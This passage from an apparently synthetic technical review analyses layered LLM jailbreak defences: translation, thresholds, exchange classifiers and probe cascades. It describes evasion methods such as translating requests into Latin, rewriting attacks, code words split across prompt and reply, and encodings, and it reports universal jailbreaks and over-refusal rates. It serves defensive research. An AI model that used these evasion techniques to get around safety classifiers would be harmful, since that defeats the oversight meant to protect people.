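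HaloGuard's results also don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because its developers don't report results for an otherwise identical model trained without them. The Sangfor filter provides better evidence, since training on both kinds of example removed nearly all its false alarms on harmless role-play. When Ming and colleagues trained the filter only on the examples that were difficult for the old filter, the false-alarm rate was 3.11% instead of 1.71%, and it caught fewer harmful prompts.

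Training the target model in more languages can reduce its own false refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety training with multilingual templates reduced Llama's false-refusal rate in Amharic from 25.0% to 0.0%. In Basque, which the training didn't include, the rate fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. This is encouraging for languages with few safety examples, but Basque is a living language and the prompts weren't literary, so the result may not extend to classical or literary requests.

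Classical and literary examples would need extra work. HaloGuard covers 46 languages, all living, and its nine legitimate purposes don't include translation or literary criticism. Its rules require harmless figurative examples for violence but not for chemical or biological weapons, so a poem that uses poison or plague as a metaphor may be less protected from false refusal. Ming and colleagues discarded a disguised training prompt if it could reasonably pass for historical or literary discussion. This keeps doubtful examples out of the harmful set, but some could have been used as harmless examples after a specialist checked them.

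### A threshold for each language

The same classifier threshold can cause very different false-alarm rates in different languages. A developer could collect harmless prompts in each language and set that language's threshold to flag, say, 1% of them. This requires no retraining and would probably help most in languages where the classifier is too strict.

A higher threshold for refusal also lets more harmful prompts through. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a method of making models refuse more harmful requests in low-resource languages. The harmless prompts that models began to refuse were closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe than the harmless prompts they still answered. But the harmful prompts they still answered were also close to the boundary, so moving it would correct one kind of mistake while causing more of the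 other. An attacker who noticed a lenient threshold for Latin could also start writing in Latin.

HaloGuard sets its thresholds by type of harm, not by language, and the published results don't show how many harmful Hindi prompts it would miss at a higher threshold, so direct evidence for setting thresholds by language is lacking. Such thresholds would also be difficult to apply because scholars often write their instructions in English and paste in a passage in another language. The developer would have to decide which threshold applies, probably by scoring the two parts separately.

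### Closer review instead of refusal

A pattern match can trigger a more careful check instead of a refusal. In the invented example, the detector's 2,088 alarms would go to a stronger model that can read the original language. Suppose this model clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. The system would then block 81 harmful requests and about 100 legitimate ones, so the final false-alarm rate would be 0.1%. It would miss 19 harmful requests, compared with 10 for the detector alone.

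Only about 2% of users would wait for the extra check, so it could use a translator that is too slow to run on every prompt. People could review the most difficult cases, but reviewing all 2,088 at three minutes each would take 104 hours and require reviewers who read the languages.

The calculation assumes that the stronger model doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. This is more likely to fail if the model receives the same faulty translation, so it should also receive the original text. The Ottoman workshop is a small piece of evidence that this can work, since Gemini correctly interpreted the word that its filter apparently misread. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends sending uncertain prompts to a larger model or a person, but doesn't report how many false refusals this prevents.

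The system could also ask users what they want the text for. An attacker could answer as easily as a historian, though, and models may not respond sensibly to the answer. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt claimed legal authority. A developer would need to check that a statement like "I am editing this for a university press" doesn't also increase refusals.

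## Combining layers and judging prompt and reply together

Translation can help a classifier detect a harmful prompt in Latin, but not one hidden in a role-play template in plain English. A pattern detector may recognise the template and still miss a new poem. A filter that checks replies can catch a harmful answer to either prompt, if it can interpret the answer. Combining these layers covers more disguises, but it takes more computation and gives the system more chances to block a legitimate request.

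### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request. A harmful request then gets through only if both layers miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for how often this happens:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 20% and they fail independently, ρ is 0 and the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, which is three times as many but still fewer than either layer misses alone.

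False alarms from combined layers add up. If each of two layers wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the errors are independent, the pair blocks 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of them. If the errors are correlated, the pair blocks fewer, because the layers flag many of the same requests.

A developer can also block a request only when both layers flag it, which produces fewer false alarms but more misses than blocking when either layer does. The table compares the two rules, using the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

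| Rule | Harmful requests missed, independent | Harmful requests missed, correlation 0.5 | Legitimate requests blocked, independent | Legitimate requests blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Either layer can block | 4% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Both layers must flag | 36% | 28% | 0.04% | 1% |

### Why layers miss the same requests

Two classifiers trained on the same collections of jailbreak prompts will probably share some gaps. Sharing a base model can have a similar effect. MrGuard, GuardReasoner and DecipherGuard's classifier are all based on Meta's Llama models, so a language that Llama handles poorly is likely to be a problem for all three.

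A faulty translation is worse, because every classifier that reads it loses the same information. Suppose a translator removes the harmful meaning from 10% of harmful prompts, and two classifiers each miss all of those and one in nine of the rest. Each classifier misses 20% overall. Even if they fail independently on the good translations, together they miss:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11%

This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.44. A third classifier would reduce the figure only to 10.1%, and no number of classifiers could bring it below 10%. Adding a layer that reads either the original text or the reply could bring it below that limit.

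### Seven safeguards, separately and together

Security advice is often based on the assumption that different kinds of safeguard make different mistakes. In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in three ways, mainly with the framing attacker, which combines stock sentences. Their seven safeguards included a safety classifier, a likelihood filter and two probes, but no translator.

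The researchers first attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately and compared which of the 100 harmful requests got through. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the classifier, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a similar average correlation, 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. After allowing for this, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The study therefore gives little evidence that particular kinds of safeguard share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they fail independently.

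In this test, each safeguard was tested on prompts developed against it, whereas the formula above applies to layers that receive the same prompt. For the second test, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The safety classifier blocked 786 of them, but the likelihood filter and one of the probes blocked none, which gave those two a correlation of 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that two layers share a weakness, or just that neither blocks anything.

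The third test is the most useful to a developer because the attacker attacked the assembled system. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna as percentages. The predicted rate is the share of requests that got through every layer when the researchers attacked each one separately.

| Combination | Best single layer | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and unusual-token check | 72 | 65 | 72 |
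| Two probes | 73 | 67 | 75 |
| Probe and instruction to refuse | 73 | 67 | 76 |
| Unusual-token check and character changes | 65 | 59 | 66 |
| Six layers, without the classifier | 65 | 47 | 57 |
| All seven layers | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No pair did better than its stronger member. The six-layer system did better than its strongest layer, but the gain was less than half of what the separate tests predicted. With all seven layers, the difference from the classifier alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

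The additional layers made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. With the classifier alone, it refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts on topics close to harmful ones, and with all seven layers it refused 83. That total includes 23 prompts that no single layer had caused the model to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between layers, since one adds an instruction to refuse and another has the model answer altered copies of the prompt. On a second set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the seven-layer system refused 398 of 400.

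These rates come from small 2023 models tested on prompts chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The interactions are less likely in a system that only inspects text, because a pattern detector, an output filter and a translator that feeds a classifier can all leave the target model's prompt unchanged.

### Three combinations from CASCADE

Luo and Han had more success with combinations. They developed CASCADE, a procedure for choosing defences at different stages. They first measured how 15 defences affected answer quality, then tested the ones that preserved it best against five attacks. The table shows the three combinations they recommend, depending on what a developer values most.

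| Priority | Checks on the prompt | Checks on the reply | Average fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Parameters in added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard and a safety reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
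| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The safety reminder is text added to the prompt, and the other components are classifiers. The attack results come from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality scores come from three newer models. The low-memory combination slightly reduced the average response time, perhaps because the model doesn't generate answers to blocked prompts.

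Prompt Guard 2, a Meta model with only 86 million parameters, works much like a pattern detector. On Vicuna it stopped every prompt from two attacks that use fixed wording. It did nothing against ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request. ReNeLLM still got harmful answers to 94 of 100 requests. WildGuard alone reduced that number to 60, and the two together reduced it to 43. WildGuard alone lowered attack success by an average of 79.9%, and adding Prompt Guard 2 increased that reduction to 86.7% with no measurable loss of answer quality. A perplexity filter performed worse, lowering attack success by only 19.2% and answer quality by 8.9%.

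Luo and Han then tested the combinations on two newer models with a different set of 200 harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Priority | Fall in attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Fall in attack success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Safe XSTest prompts rejected, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe XSTest prompts rejected, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0 | 96.3 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Answer quality | 92.3 | 96.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
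| Low memory | 90.4 | 84.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The averages obscure large differences because they weight every attack equally, including attacks that rarely worked in the first place. On GPT-5.4-mini, the answer-quality combination let through 3 of 1,000 harmful requests across the five attacks and the low-memory combination let through 44, although their averages make them look almost equally safe. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReNeLLM still succeeded with 57% of requests against the low-memory combination.

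The results give little evidence about foreign languages. None of the 15 defences is a translator, and Luo and Han didn't test the combinations against an attack that translates requests into nine languages. That attack got harmful answers to all 100 requests from Vicuna without a defence, and to none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 without one. The five attacks they used against the combinations work on unprotected models, so an attacker who adapts to a combination would probably do better against it.

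### When prompt and reply each look harmless

Checking the prompt and the reply separately can miss meaning that depends on both, and adding more layers of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose a user sets up a word game in which "the guest" means a sourdough starter, and the model replies, "Feed the guest twice a day and keep it warm." The subject is clear only to someone who reads both, because the prompt contains no advice and the reply alone could be about a visitor.

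Anthropic found that attackers had used this weakness against its earlier classifiers, which read prompts and replies separately. In some attacks, the model referred to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. In others, attackers split the request into harmless-looking pieces within the prompt. Both kinds of attack can make the model less capable, though the loss varied widely between attacks. One attack reduced the model's score on a science test from 74% to 32%.

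Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the classifier first judges the prompt alone. It then reads the reply in small batches while the target model is still writing, and can stop the reply at any point. A developer can therefore show users the reply as the model writes it, which the backtranslation defence does not allow.

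The first exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic then developed versions that use less computation, and the table compares all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation compared with the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production requests refused |
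|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. The rates differ by that much, but with so few successes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Combining the results of the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, gives stronger evidence of an improvement. But those systems differ from the earlier one in other ways too, so reading prompt and reply together may not explain all of it.

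Anthropic reports that its final system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, although that rate also includes correct blocks. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from its original system's rate of 0.38%. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the test questions. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports finding universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with an automated method, so the testers' failure to find one in the final system doesn't mean that none exist. The tests covered only chemical, biological,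 radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by language.

### Screening everything cheaply

The final system uses so little compute because the large exchange classifier runs on only about 5.5% of exchanges. A probe on the target model's activations screens every exchange and selects which ones to send to the classifier. The system then refuses about one in 110 of those, based on a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores.

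The cost of checking an average exchange is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the first and second checks, and e is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In the version with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no extra compute because the target model has already computed the activations, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is about one-eighth of the two-classifier total, which matches Anthropic's reported saving.

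The first check saves compute by clearing most exchanges. If it could only block them, and blocked 2%, the more compute-intensive classifier would still have to read the other 98%.

The risk is that a harmful exchange gets through if the first check clears it by mistake. The two checks then behave more like layers that must both flag a request, where misses add up. Anthropic's developers dealt with this in the two-classifier version by making the first check very sensitive. If a first check misses 1% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of legitimate ones, and the second misses 20% and flags 2%, independent errors would give:

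harmful exchanges missed = 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%

legitimate exchanges blocked = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%

The first check hardly increases the number of missed attacks here, and it removes most of the false refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. They chose the weights using the test attacks, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

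This seems to contradict Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose probes stopped none of the framing attacker's prompts on Vicuna. But each of their probes read one layer of the model and judged only the prompt, while Anthropic's probe reads every layer and judges the whole exchange, including the reply. The comparison of correlations also used a fixed collection of attacks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker adjusted its prompts to each probe.

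### When the reply needs translating

Checking the reply reduces the need to translate the prompt when the two are in different languages. If a user writes in Latin and the target model replies in English, an English classifier can assess the reply even if it can't process the prompt. Harmful content also tends to be more explicit in replies than in prompts.

A model often answers in the user's language, and an attacker can ask for a reply in Latin and translate it later. The reply then needs translation as much as the prompt did. X-Guard lost accuracy outside English on test texts that were replies, so other filters that translate replies may have the same problem.

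Replies are usually longer than prompts, so they also take more time to translate. At the speeds measured for Latin, GPT-5 would take more than three minutes to translate a 20-sentence reply one sentence at a time, and the small NLLB model would take 14 seconds. The system could translate each sentence as the target model generates it, but users would still have to wait if the translator couldn't keep up. A multilingual classifier would avoid this wait in languages it handles well.

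Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised replies, such as those in Base64, can be understood without the prompt. The system can handle these with a decoder for known encodings instead of translation. A reply that uses code words can't be understood without the prompt, so if the prompt is in a language that the exchange classifier can't read, the system has to translate both prompt and reply.

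The exchange classifier can also use the prompt to avoid a false refusal, for example when a violent reply is a translation of a war memoir that the user supplied.

A probe might avoid some of this translation because it reads the activations of the target model, which has to understand a Latin request to answer it well. A developer would have to test whether a probe trained mostly on English would recognise harm in Latin.

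### An order for the checks

The evidence favours putting cheap checks first and using most of them to decide which exchanges need closer attention:

1. A language detector, a decoder for known encodings and a small pattern detector read every prompt.
2. If they find a disguise or a language that the main classifier reads poorly, a stronger classifier receives the original prompt with its decoded or translated version. It blocks the prompt if the meaning is clearly harmful.
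3. The target model receives the original prompt, without added instructions or altered wording.
4. A probe or small classifier follows the prompt and reply together while the target model writes.
5. If the exchange looks suspicious, a larger exchange classifier reads it, with a translation where necessary, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

A developer without access to the target model's activations would need a small classifier in step 4, which would take more compute. A very reliable pattern, such as an exact copy of a known jailbreak, could justify refusing immediately in step 1.

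Nobody appears to have published a test of this whole sequence. A developer would have to attack the assembled system to test it, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests underestimated both successful attacks and false refusals.

The most dangerous mistake would be for the lightweight checks to clear a disguised prompt they can't decode. Until a developer has tested these checks in a given language, every exchange in that language could go straight to the larger classifier. If untested languages made up 1% of traffic, the share reaching that classifier in a system like Anthropic's would rise from 5.5% to at most 6.5%.
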